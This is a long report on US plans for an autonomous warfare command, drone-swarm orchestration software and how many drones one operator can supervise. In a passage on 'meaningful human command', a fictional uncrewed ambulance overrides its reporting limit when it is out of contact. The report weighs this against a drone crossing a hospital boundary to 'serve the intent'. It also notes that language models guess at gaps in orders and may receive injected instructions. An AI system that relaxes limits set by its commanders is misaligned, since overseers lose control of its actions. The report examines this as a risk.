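Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. US law already lets the president establish combatant commands, so the need for authorisation is clearest for the service-like powers. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation could get the headquarters started, but he can delegate only powers he already has, and a successor could take them back.

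Congress had not enacted a provision for a robotics command by early December. The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill included one but the House committee's did not, according to Federal Budget IQ, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but both houses still had to pass the bill. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Republican and Democrat, did not mention the command in their announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does contain a framework for making certain small drones work together and a plan for "drone-centric" reconnaissance units. Both could benefit ordinary formations, whatever happens to AutoWarCom.

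Funding is a separate obstacle, because a defence authorisation bill sets policy and spending limits but does not provide most of the money. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the Pentagon expects to pay for AutoWarCom's start from a reconciliation bill, and that in October it was doubtful Congress would pass one. DAWG was also relying on reconciliation. If the bill fails, the Pentagon could still appoint a commander and staff, but they would have much less to command.

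### Special Operations Command as a precedent

The United States already has a combatant command that can do its own buying, Special Operations Command. Its origins go back to April 1980, when an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed in the desert and eight servicemen died. The rescue force came from several services whose units were not used to working together. Many in Congress also thought that the services neglected special operations in favour of their main missions. Congress passed a law to create the command in 1986, and it opened the following year.

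Special Operations Command prepares its own budget and buys equipment specific to special operations. The services still pay its people and supply standard equipment. For example, the Army provides a Black Hawk helicopter, and Special Operations Command pays for the refuelling probe and radar that let it fly long distances at low level in the dark. The command trains commandos from every service, but regional commanders usually direct them once they deploy.

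Preparing a force and using it can therefore be separate jobs even when one headquarters has service-like powers. The bodies that Congress and the Pentagon considered in 2026 divide the work as follows:

| Body | Buying | Preparing forces | Directing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Command's autonomous warfare command | No separate power announced | Draws on the services and DAWG | In Southern Command's region |
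| Portfolio manager | Controls most smaller programmes | Oversees the development of tactics | None |
| Senate committee's proposed command | Limited commercial purchases | Force generation, joint training and doctrine | Through other combatant commands |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Wants service-like powers | Works with a component command in each service | Not yet settled |
| Special Operations Command | Equipment peculiar to special operations | Trains special operations forces | Mostly through regional commanders |

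Special Operations Command is a less reassuring precedent on funding. Forty years of legal authority have not protected it from budget problems that AutoWarCom may face in its first year. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator quoted the command's former head, General Bryan Fenton, who had complained of flat budgets and a 14 per cent fall in buying power. The senator added that not all of a $1.6 billion increase from the previous year's reconciliation bill had gone where Congress intended.

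The two commands also differ in how easy it is to decide what they should own. Commandos are a small community with unusual missions, so it is fairly easy to identify the equipment that only they use. Drones, however, are becoming ordinary equipment. If an infantry platoon carries a small quadcopter to look over the next hill, it is hard to see why AutoWarCom should own the quadcopter when the Army owns the platoon's radio. Hegseth and Congress would have to decide which drones belong to the command and which stay with ordinary units.

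### Unmanned branches in Ukraine and Russia

In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces. The branch commands its own drone regiments and brigades. Some attack targets deep inside Russia, such as oil refineries, while others reinforce important sectors of the front. Ordinary brigades keep their own drone companies and battalions, which answer to the brigade commander. Ukraine's security service and military intelligence also carry out long-range drone attacks.

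The twelve drones on the river would normally belong to the brigade. If Russian troops gathered on the far bank for a crossing, a unit from the Unmanned Systems Forces might arrive with more drones and more experienced pilots to attack them and their supply trucks. But the brigade's crews would already know that the farmer drives a tractor along the bank at night.

The branch has grown partly by taking over successful units. The Achilles regiment, for example, began as a drone battalion in an assault brigade. Moving to the branch lets a unit expand and work across the front, but its old brigade has to build a replacement.

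Robert Brovdi, who took command of the branch in June 2025, has said that it makes up about 2 per cent of Ukraine's armed forces and accounts for roughly a third of verified Russian losses. If the figures are right, this is a remarkable result for such a small force. They do not show how much of the result comes from having a separate branch, because the branch gathered many of Ukraine's best crews, who might have done almost as well elsewhere. The totals also credit the branch with the targets it attacked, although ordinary infantry and artillery often make those attacks possible by holding the line.

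Russia followed with its own Unmanned Systems Forces. Defence minister Andrei Belousov announced the plan in December 2024, and in November 2025 the branch's deputy commander said it had formed regiments and battalions. The best-known model for such units is Rubikon, a drone centre that the defence ministry created in 2024. Its detachments move to priority sectors, where they hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. Russian ground units keep their own drone crews, as Ukrainian brigades do.

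A Russian case from September 2024 illustrates one danger of leaving specialists under ordinary commanders. Two well-known drone operators, who used the call signs Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their drone unit. They blamed him in a video they recorded before the assault. A separate branch makes it harder for a commander who is short of infantry to send skilled pilots into assaults, though it may also hinder a commander who has a good reason to use them differently.

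Congressional staff told reporters that the Ukrainian and Russian branches had both influenced the Senate's proposal. But Ukraine and Russia are each fighting mainly along one front, under a single national command, whereas AutoWarCom would have to divide its forces among regional commanders preparing for different wars. A drone boat that suits the Persian Gulf may be useless in the Arctic. AutoWarCom would also operate alongside the services, while the Ukrainian and Russian branches are more like services themselves.

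### Taking drones away from the units that need them

The Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the interests of the US Air Force and Space Force, told senators in a June letter that a robotics command would slow the development of uncrewed systems and "hinder their effective employment" (quoted in its *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command*). The association has an interest in keeping drones with the Air Force, but it has a point about effective use, because a squadron or brigade that borrows drones for each operation has fewer chances to learn how to use them.

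When a brigade with no drones of its own receives some from a separate command, the visiting crews do not know which tracks flood or which radio channel the neighbouring company uses. The brigade's officers, in turn, may not know how long a battery lasts in the cold. If the drones come only for operations, the brigade will also have trained without them, and its plans will tend to treat them as a useful extra. This is roughly the habit that supporters of a separate command want to break.

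The reply is that a command can own drones without keeping them at its own headquarters. It could attach the same crews to the same brigade for a year, as Special Operations Command supplies units to regional commanders, or it could leave small drones with the brigade and lend it only the scarcer ones. This is a good answer if the command does it. But a headquarters that needs to prove its value will be tempted to keep its best crews for operations it can take credit for, and the brigade commander will have little power to object.

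Senator Wicker makes a different argument for the new command, which he says "would standardize the way the entire armed services use unmanned systems in combat" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft). Standard control stations would help a brigade with three makes of drone. But the portfolio manager can already impose technical standards, so Wicker's argument supports a new command only if the services also need common tactics. Some common rules, such as how drones identify themselves to friendly troops, would be useful everywhere, but a drone that hunts submarines and one that scouts for infantry have less to gain from a shared manual.

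Another objection is the cost of adding a four-star post and a supporting headquarters in every service, when Hegseth has said he wants to cut the number of four-star generals by a fifth. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* warns against creating a command mainly to give a subject a senior advocate, because places in senior decision-making are limited. It cites 2019, when the United States created the Space Force and Space Command at nearly the same time, which gave space both a service chief and a four-star commander. AutoWarCom would avoid that duplication by putting both roles in one organisation, but the officer who argues for more drones would then also advise on whether a campaign needs them. The services and regional commanders would have to raise any doubts about that advice.

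Supporters of a separate command can point out that the existing arrangement has had years to work. Replicator tried to speed up the services from outside and fell well short of its target, while Ukraine and Russia were using hundreds of thousands of drones. This strongly supports giving somebody the power to overrule slow programmes, but it is less reason to give the same person command of the drones, since most of the delays Hegseth described in June were in production and fielding.

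Central buying and central direction also suit different kinds of drone. Small, cheap drones are best suited to central buying, because thousands of units need much the same thing and a large order lowers the price. They are poorly suited to central direction, because a platoon needs its quadcopter within minutes and nobody in a distant headquarters can see the hill it wants to look over. Long-range attack drones are closer to the reverse, because only a few units need them and one commander can sensibly choose among targets hundreds of kilometres apart. Ukraine's division of labour roughly follows this pattern. AutoWarCom's approved mission covers affordable uncrewed forces in general, so its first commander will have to decide which of them a brigade may keep.

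## Can a commander's intent be turned into machine tasks?

Someone has to turn the commander's order into routes, heights and camera settings for the twelve drones on the river. In most forces the crews do this, filling in what the order leaves out. Supporters of an orchestration layer want software to do it for a whole group of vehicles, starting from an order in ordinary speech.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch-screen instructions into "machine execution" (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted plain language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

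The brigade commander's order includes three of those four elements. The desired effect is for headquarters to learn of any crossing, the constraint is the hospital, and the timing is overnight, with reports within five minutes. The commander set no priorities, which isn't a problem as long as there are enough drones for every task.

### From an order to a flight plan

The software first has to match "the river" and "the hospital" to places on a map, set a margin around the hospital and fix the hour at which "overnight" ends. It also has to turn "vehicle" into a list of objects that an image-recognition program can detect, and that list must either include or exclude tractors.

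The software then writes the order out as goals and limits that a computer can test. A drone must pass every point on the bank at least once every five minutes, no drone may enter the hospital boundary, and headquarters must receive a report of every vehicle on the list. This changes the order slightly, because the commander wanted to know about crossings and the software has substituted an interval between visits, which it can measure.

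Dividing the work is mostly arithmetic. At 60 km/h a drone flies 1 km a minute, so it can patrol a 2.5 km stretch out and back in five minutes. Eight drones cover the 20 km, leaving four of the twelve for relief. The brigade needs only three for relief if a quarter of the drones are on the ground at any time. To assign the drones, the software compares their batteries, cameras and distances from each stretch. The drone with the best night camera might get the stretch where trees hang over the water, even if another drone is closer.

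Next, the software checks the plan for collisions, flat batteries and routes that cross the hospital boundary. A good check would also find that the plan could miss the five-minute limit. A truck that enters the water just after a drone has turned back from the end of its stretch could go unseen for nearly five minutes, leaving no time to rule out the tractor and send a report. If those steps take one minute, a drone has to return every four minutes. Each stretch then shrinks to 2 km, and the brigade needs ten drones in the air, leaving only two for relief. Eight in the air are enough if the commander counts the five minutes from when a camera detects the truck.

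The commander can make that choice only if the software shows how it interpreted the order next to the routes. Otherwise, the eight coloured lines on the map look equally convincing whether timing starts at the water or at the camera.

Once the commander has approved the plan, the drones take off. The software monitors their positions, batteries and sightings, and replans when these no longer fit the plan. By then it is hard to catch a mistake in the original interpretation of the order, because the software tests each new plan against its own version of the order, and a plan can satisfy every limit but still miss what the commander wanted.

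### When only five drones are left

Suppose that by three in the morning jamming and accidents have brought down seven drones. If the other five spread out evenly, each patrols 4 km and returns to the end of its stretch every eight minutes. If they keep to the five-minute interval, they cover 12.5 km and leave 7.5 km unwatched. The commander never said whether the longer interval or the unwatched stretch would be worse.

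The software could try to calculate an answer. If a truck is equally likely to cross anywhere at any time, and stays in view near the bank afterwards, the longer patrols would spot about 86 per cent of crossings within five minutes, compared with 62.5 per cent if the drones kept to the shorter ones. A program that maximises timely sightings would therefore spread the drones out.

But trucks are more likely to cross in some places than others. If the only good ford lies in one 5 km section, two drones could keep visiting that section every five minutes while the other three visit the remaining 15 km every ten. A lieutenant who knew that the commander feared a raid across the ford would probably do this, and one who didn't know could radio and ask. The software must have the priority in advance, prompt someone for it, or use a default that somebody chose before the battle.

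The question also arises again whenever a battery runs low. With one of the five on the ground, the other four must either lengthen the interval to ten minutes or stop covering half the river.

### Four ways to coordinate the drones

A central planner is a single program that collects every drone's position and battery level, works out a plan for the whole group and sends each drone its part. The commander can see the whole plan before take-off. A change, such as a wider margin around the hospital, reaches every drone that still has a link. When drones are lost, the planner balances frequent visits against full coverage using weights that its designers or the commander set. Drones that lose the link can only continue with the last plan they received, and if the planner's computer fails, no drone gets a new plan.

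In a hierarchy, some vehicles direct others. The Pentagon tested a small hierarchy on 8 January 2026 in an experiment called Swarm Forge, described in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. One drone led three expendable attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone then located them, but a commander would need to know which part the machine did.

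Twelve drones would make three groups of that size, each responsible for about 6.7 km of river. The commander knows which group has which section and can give one group a new task without disturbing the others. But unless the groups share drones, uneven losses mean that some sections are visited less often. If two groups have two survivors each and the third has one, the larger groups return to the ends of their stretches every seven minutes or so, while the lone drone takes more than thirteen. Each group also needs a drone that can take over from its leader, or losing the leader could leave the other three without direction.

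Drones can also divide the work by agreement. In one common method, each drone calculates a score for how much time and battery a task would take and sends it to the others, and the drone with the lowest score takes the task. A Pentagon solicitation that DefenseScoop (2026) describes asked for something similar, with AI agents that coordinate the roles of robotic systems and decentralised control to avoid a single point of failure. When the truck disappears behind the hospital, the drone with the lowest score for reaching the far side goes there, and its neighbours cover its stretch. The commander can predict that a drone will go but may not know which one. Changing how the drones calculate the score lets the commander influence the choice. This method only works while the drones are in contact. If jamming splits the group in two, each half may treat the other as lost and send a drone after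 the same truck.

Simple local rules need even less communication. Each drone might keep its patrol midway between those of its neighbours. When one drops out, the drones on either side move into the gap, the next ones adjust in turn, and the remaining drones gradually become evenly spaced again. The commander can predict the spacing but not where a particular drone will be at a given time. Changing the group's behaviour means changing the rule for every drone, and a spacing rule cannot send one drone to a specific place, such as the back of a hospital.

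| Method | What the commander can predict | What the commander can change | What happens with five survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Each drone's route, while the link works | Any route or limit, from one place | Depends on the weights in the planner |
| Hierarchy | Which group has which section | One group's task, through its leader | Depends on which groups lost drones |
| Agreement among vehicles | How the drones will share work, but not always which drone does what | Tasks and the way drones calculate cost | Depends on how they score gaps and delays |
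| Simple local rules | The general pattern | The rule that every drone follows | Even spacing gives an eight-minute interval |

The last row of the table shows how easily a designer can make a decision that belongs to the commander. After the losses in that row, an even-spacing rule lengthens the interval to eight minutes without anyone considering the alternative. If the designer had fixed each patrol at 2.5 km, the same losses would leave 7.5 km of river unwatched. Neither design is faulty, but the commander should find out which one the brigade has before relying on it.

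A force can combine these methods. A central planner might draw up the brigade's routes. If the drones lost contact with headquarters, they would switch to agreeing among themselves, and if they also lost contact with each other, they would follow a spacing rule. That would keep them working, but the commander would have to know which method each drone was using to know whether a new instruction would have any effect.

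Experience so far gives little guidance on which combination is best. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes true military swarming as largely unproven in combat. Earlier US Navy trials were fairly undemanding. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, one series used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreographed manoeuvres.

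### The $100 million competition

DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition on 13 January 2026 and closed entries twelve days later. Companies had to be ready for the first round of tests within ten days of selection, and harder rounds were to follow over about six months. A company that failed a round was eliminated, and no company could join after the first round. The Pentagon expected to make several awards and promised follow-on contracts to companies whose software worked.

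The Pentagon wanted only software. NextGenDefense reports that it had to work with existing air, ground and sea vehicles after minimal modification, and within limits that the operator sets. One of the sample orders in the guidance to companies, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", specifies a diagonal formation and contains little intent to interpret.

In another sample, closer to the river, the vehicles must hold their position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software needs the location of the line, a definition of a threat and at least one sensor that stays on while the vehicles conserve power. It also needs instructions for what to do if a threat crosses, because the order only specifies when to stop waiting. A person would usually know from the rest of the briefing whether to follow, attack or withdraw.

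A third example is DIU's order to "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure", which Strachan quotes in *Team Players*. If the vessel's radar can detect the drone at 25 km, the drone can't follow both instructions. The operator has to say which matters more, or the software has to prompt the operator to choose.

The competition also required entrants' software to work with an intermittent connection, and the software might eventually have to run without access to remote computers. It also had to show operators accurately how much contact they had, "preventing false assumptions of control". On the river, a drone that last reported ten minutes ago should look different on the map from one that is sending live video. Otherwise the commander may order it behind the hospital and wrongly assume it has gone there.

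Most of what is publicly known about the entrants comes from news reports. In February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected. The Decoder identifies one partner as Applied Intuition and reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI were also taking part. Defense Magazine's *SpaceX Enters the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Race for Voice-Controlled Drone Swarms* adds Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI, but does not make clear whether they lead their own bids.

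People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets. Several defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translation because they were concerned about building it into weapons.

This is a sensible limit, but a language model that only translates can still make decisions that belong to the commander. If it turns "watch the river" into "visit every point at least every eight minutes", it has decided how often each point needs checking, and every drone will act on that decision. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change what the vehicles do. An attacker might also insert instructions. Restricting the model to translation therefore helps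 most when its output is a short list of goals and limits that a person can read before any vehicle moves.

The Pentagon has not yet published results. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme and would release the results once the competition was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement, as reported there, included no winners and no figures for how accurately any entrant's software had carried out orders.

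In February, Scout AI (2026) released a video of its Fury software turning a commander's objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. The company says it used real hardware and no scripted control. The video is good evidence that software can turn a stated objective into physical movement. But one video that the vendor chose to release can't show how often the software misinterprets orders, or whether it detects when an order is incomplete.

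### Human command and machine control

The idea that people should command and machines should control predates the competition. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm set out a detailed version in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute. They argue for "decision-centric" warfare, in which a force tries to make better and faster decisions than its enemy and to make the enemy's choices harder, instead of relying mainly on destroying enemy forces. They would replace some large, expensive units with many smaller ones that commanders can combine in different ways.

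In one scheme, a commander decides on the approach and the tasks. A machine-enabled control system then looks for suitable units and proposes how to use them, and the commander accepts or rejects the proposal. This keeps authority with people while the machine works through the possible combinations, which multiply quickly as units get smaller and more numerous.

One especially useful proposal is to let command follow whatever links still work, rather than try to build a network that keeps every unit in touch with a fixed headquarters. If a brigade loses contact with the drones watching a river, a company commander who can still reach four of them could take charge of those four, and the software would plan for them alone. The four drones could visit 10 km of bank every five minutes. The company commander would have to know which 10 km the brigade cares about, so the plan depends on one person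 having explained the purpose to another before the links failed.

### The casualty and the 5 per cent limit

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", which treats the machine as something like a subordinate. Their April 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle used as an ambulance.

A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Enemy air defences prevent aircraft from coming, so the commander decides to use the ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one that debris may block, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander picks the partly covered route and gives concealment priority over speed.

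The commander also says when the vehicle must report back. If its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, it must report immediately. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the total travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission, route and main limits, as a soldier would.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and informs the commander. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

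Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success for mission command, and many officers would welcome the same decision from a human driver. The detour adds less than three minutes to a 40-minute journey, while waiting for a reply could result in a death. But the commander had not said what to do if a message failed, and the vehicle gave the mission's purpose priority over a limit when nobody could have stopped it.

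The same reasoning would be dangerous on the river, where a drone that has lost its link and is about to lose the truck could cross the hospital boundary to "serve the intent". The commander therefore has to separate limits that a machine may relax when it is out of contact, such as the 5 per cent delay, from limits that it may never break, such as the hospital boundary. If an order lists both without distinguishing them, software can't safely work out which one it may relax.

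The threshold also needs careful wording. If software measured each change of route separately, a vehicle could make a series of 4 per cent detours and never have to report. A limit on the total delay would prevent this.

The paper credits S. Kate Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. Devitt's version deals more directly with lost contact. It proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. A commander would set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations, and the directive would still apply after the radios failed. For the river, it might tell the drones to protect the five-minute interval at the ford, thin out elsewhere and never cross the hospital boundary.

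Hepworth and colleagues use their story to revise the earlier ratings of how well mission command suits machines. They change all four principles with a mixed rating, including commander's intent, to "Yes", two of them with qualifications. The story can't support that change, because they decided when writing it that the vehicle would understand the order. It is more useful as a specification, since an engineer could build the reporting limits and test whether a real vehicle stays within them.

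### Shared training and judgement

The main objection to all these schemes is that commanders leave most of their intent unspoken and rely on the training that officers share. Suppose a commander asks for reports of vehicles crossing a river, but forty enemy soldiers wade across instead. Any lieutenant would report them at once, but a program that searches for objects on a list might record the soldiers without reporting them, because the list includes only vehicles.

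This objection was stronger when control software contained only what its programmers had written. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of writing about war and would probably identify the forty soldiers as important. But it would not have been told what this commander discussed with the staff on Tuesday, or that the brigade plans to cross the river itself and wants the far bank left quiet. The model's ability to fill such gaps can produce wrong guesses as well as right ones, all worded equally fluently.

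There is also no good way to measure how much a machine has understood. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not agreed on how to define it for the machine. People may also see understanding that isn't there. In one of the paper's examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm, and the soldiers could easily conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant. They might then expect it to stay with the sergeant in a situation where the quirk sends it somewhere else.

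One reply is to make the limits explicit. Strachan wants any authority that people delegate to such software to be clearly stated, constrained and reversible, rather than inferred by the software. Researchers have developed formal vocabularies for this, including Onto4MAT, which represents missions, roles and constraints in a form that both people and machines can use. Explicit limits work well for a hospital boundary but less well for the forty soldiers, because a commander can't write a rule for a case they haven't thought of, and trying to cover every case would mean no longer giving a short statement of intent.

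Simulating the plan can reveal some of the missing cases. Before dusk, the brigade's staff could run it a thousand times, removing drones at random, cutting links and changing the truck's route. Every run with fewer than eight drones in the air would expose the choice between a longer interval and a gap, which the commander could then settle before the night began. But the simulation contains only what its designers put in, so if they modelled vehicles and forgot infantry, it would never test the plan against soldiers wading across.

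The remaining reply is to have the software ask for clarification, as a good subordinate would. But the orchestrator is also meant to adapt a plan without stopping to ask for new instructions, according to Breaking Defense. Constant questions would also add to the operator's workload, and a drone without a communications link can't send any.

A workable compromise is for the software to ask the commander early, and only when the answer would change the plan. It can draw up a plan for each plausible reading of the order and compare them. If the routes and reports come out the same, it doesn't need to ask. If they differ, it can ask before take-off, while the commander is still available: "If fewer than eight drones can fly, should they visit less often or leave part of the bank uncovered?" It can then load the answer onto the drones.

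The software still has to detect that an order has more than one reading, and a language model's tendency to fill gaps makes this harder. Testers could measure this fairly easily by giving each program a hundred orders, half of them with something important missing, and counting how often it asks the right question and how often it goes ahead without asking.

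## How many systems can one person direct?

An operator has to spend time on every software prompt, blocked route and lost link. How much attention each machine needs determines fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct. Fan-out largely determines whether buying more vehicles saves personnel. A force with 1,000 drones in the air needs 1,000 operators on duty if each can direct one drone, 250 if each can direct four, and 100 if each can direct ten. In Ukraine, even a small attack drone takes several people, so adding drones still means adding people.

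A high fan-out reduces the number of operators, but not the number of people needed to support the drones. If a drone's battery lasts 20 minutes, keeping 1,000 in the air takes 3,000 battery changes an hour. At two minutes per change, that requires 100 people working constantly, as many as it takes to direct the drones at a fan-out of ten.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain fan-out in terms of two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably while unattended. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. The idea comes from research on robots such as Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, and the basic estimate is:

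fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each drone flies acceptably for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those nine minutes the operator can spend a minute on each of nine other drones, so the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

The estimate assumes that the operator is busy every second, that the drones need help one at a time, and that the operator notices immediately and always turns to the right one. It also treats the drones as identical and independent, whereas an operator with three makes of drone loses time switching between them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit to this example would reduce the number of drones from ten to seven.

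Cummings and Mitchell also revise the formula so that interaction time includes the time a drone waits for the operator's attention. If each intervention takes one minute and the drone waits two minutes for it, the estimate falls to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. A force that had planned for ten drones per operator would need two and a half times as many operators.

The revised formula treats waiting as time the operator has used. That makes sense when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed the problem. It is harder to justify when drones are queuing, because the operator is then working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many drones a particular person could direct.

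In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in an easier and a harder half-hour session. The drones waited mostly because operators failed to notice problems, which accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the estimates of how many drones one person could control in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software.

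One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the designs reliably, but the result suggests that software meant to reduce an operator's workload can also take up their attention.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

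The best-known field evidence for a much higher fan-out is now five years old and comes from OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2017. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight* describes the programme's aim as letting small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two teams of developers took part in the final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One set out to learn whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the other team's operators.

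The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. They could start a prepared plan or choose a task, such as surveying the outside of a building. The software then picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, the software could send a replacement. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the tasks to the plays a quarterback chooses in American football.

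The fan-out could be so high because operators directed groups of robots. Cummings and Mitchell had found that operators in earlier simulations controlled between one and twelve aircraft. But if one order keeps ten robots busy, the "machine" in the formula is a group of ten, and an operator who can handle ten groups controls 100 robots. A 2018 survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, likewise reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator directs the swarm instead of its individual members.

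Adams and colleagues collected data from two operators over twelve shifts, four of them indoors with only simulated vehicles. The operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. An algorithm combined these readings with noise levels to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the operators to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

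The algorithm classed 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, as overload, but the share was higher in some periods. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload.

Sorting out a fault with thirty vehicles can evidently be harder than directing a hundred working ones. The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came the next day, when the mobile network was failing and the team was restarting the system with just thirty simulated vehicles.

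Later that afternoon the team launched real drones in strong winds, and some of the older ones began to crash. The operator wasn't receiving position updates and could not order the others home until the connection returned. In other shifts, vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, or their reported positions were half a minute or more out of date.

Problems like these also took away the advantage of directing groups. At one point the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks, so the operator had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The operator recalled feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the vehicles.

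Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots in realistic missions. Their results support this for trained experts with a good deal of help. Both operators had worked on the project for four years and had helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on orders. The measured shifts with one operator involved at most 93 real vehicles, and the rest were simulated.

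The workload figures are also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job, was estimated from a model instead of measured. The noise meter often failed, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The 3 per cent figure is therefore rough evidence that overload was usually brief, and it doesn't show how often a newly trained soldier would be overloaded under fire.

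### Trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent demonstrations have involved fewer vehicles but more military equipment. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off and send footage to operators on the ground. In 2026 the French company Thales began flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several drones (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*).

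Better software could lengthen neglect time. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) describes a test in Oklahoma in which Shield AI's Hivemind coordinated two very different types of drone. One type circled overhead and relayed messages to faster attack drones, while the software changed routes and reassigned targets without human intervention. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the U.S. Army combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles in a live-fire demonstration in Germany in November 2026.

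These trials are good evidence that the technology is improving, but a short demonstration can't show how many drones an operator could direct through a whole night of jamming and breakdowns. There is probably no single answer, either. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number would be impractical.

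### Supervising movement and approving force

An operator can usually put off a decision about movement. A drone that needs a new route can circle for two minutes, though this uses battery and reduces coverage. Decisions to use force are harder to postpone because the target may move or civilians may arrive. Several are also likely to arise at once, because the same event, such as an enemy column coming into view, gives many drones a target.

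Suppose one operator supervises ten attack drones and needs 30 seconds to check each target before approving an attack. If the drones find ten trucks at even intervals over an hour, the checks take five minutes in total. If they find all ten in the same minute, the operator does not begin checking the last one until four and a half minutes later, by which time a truck moving at 40 km/h has travelled 3 km. The operator has the same amount of work that hour but can't keep up when the targets appear together.

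One way to avoid the queue is to let the software attack unless somebody objects. The most automated version in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did this, giving the operator 30 seconds to veto each decision to arm or fire. If ten drones were about to fire at once, the operator would have three seconds for each. A slow operator would then let drones attack targets that nobody has checked, whereas the same delay would lose targets if the drones needed approval.

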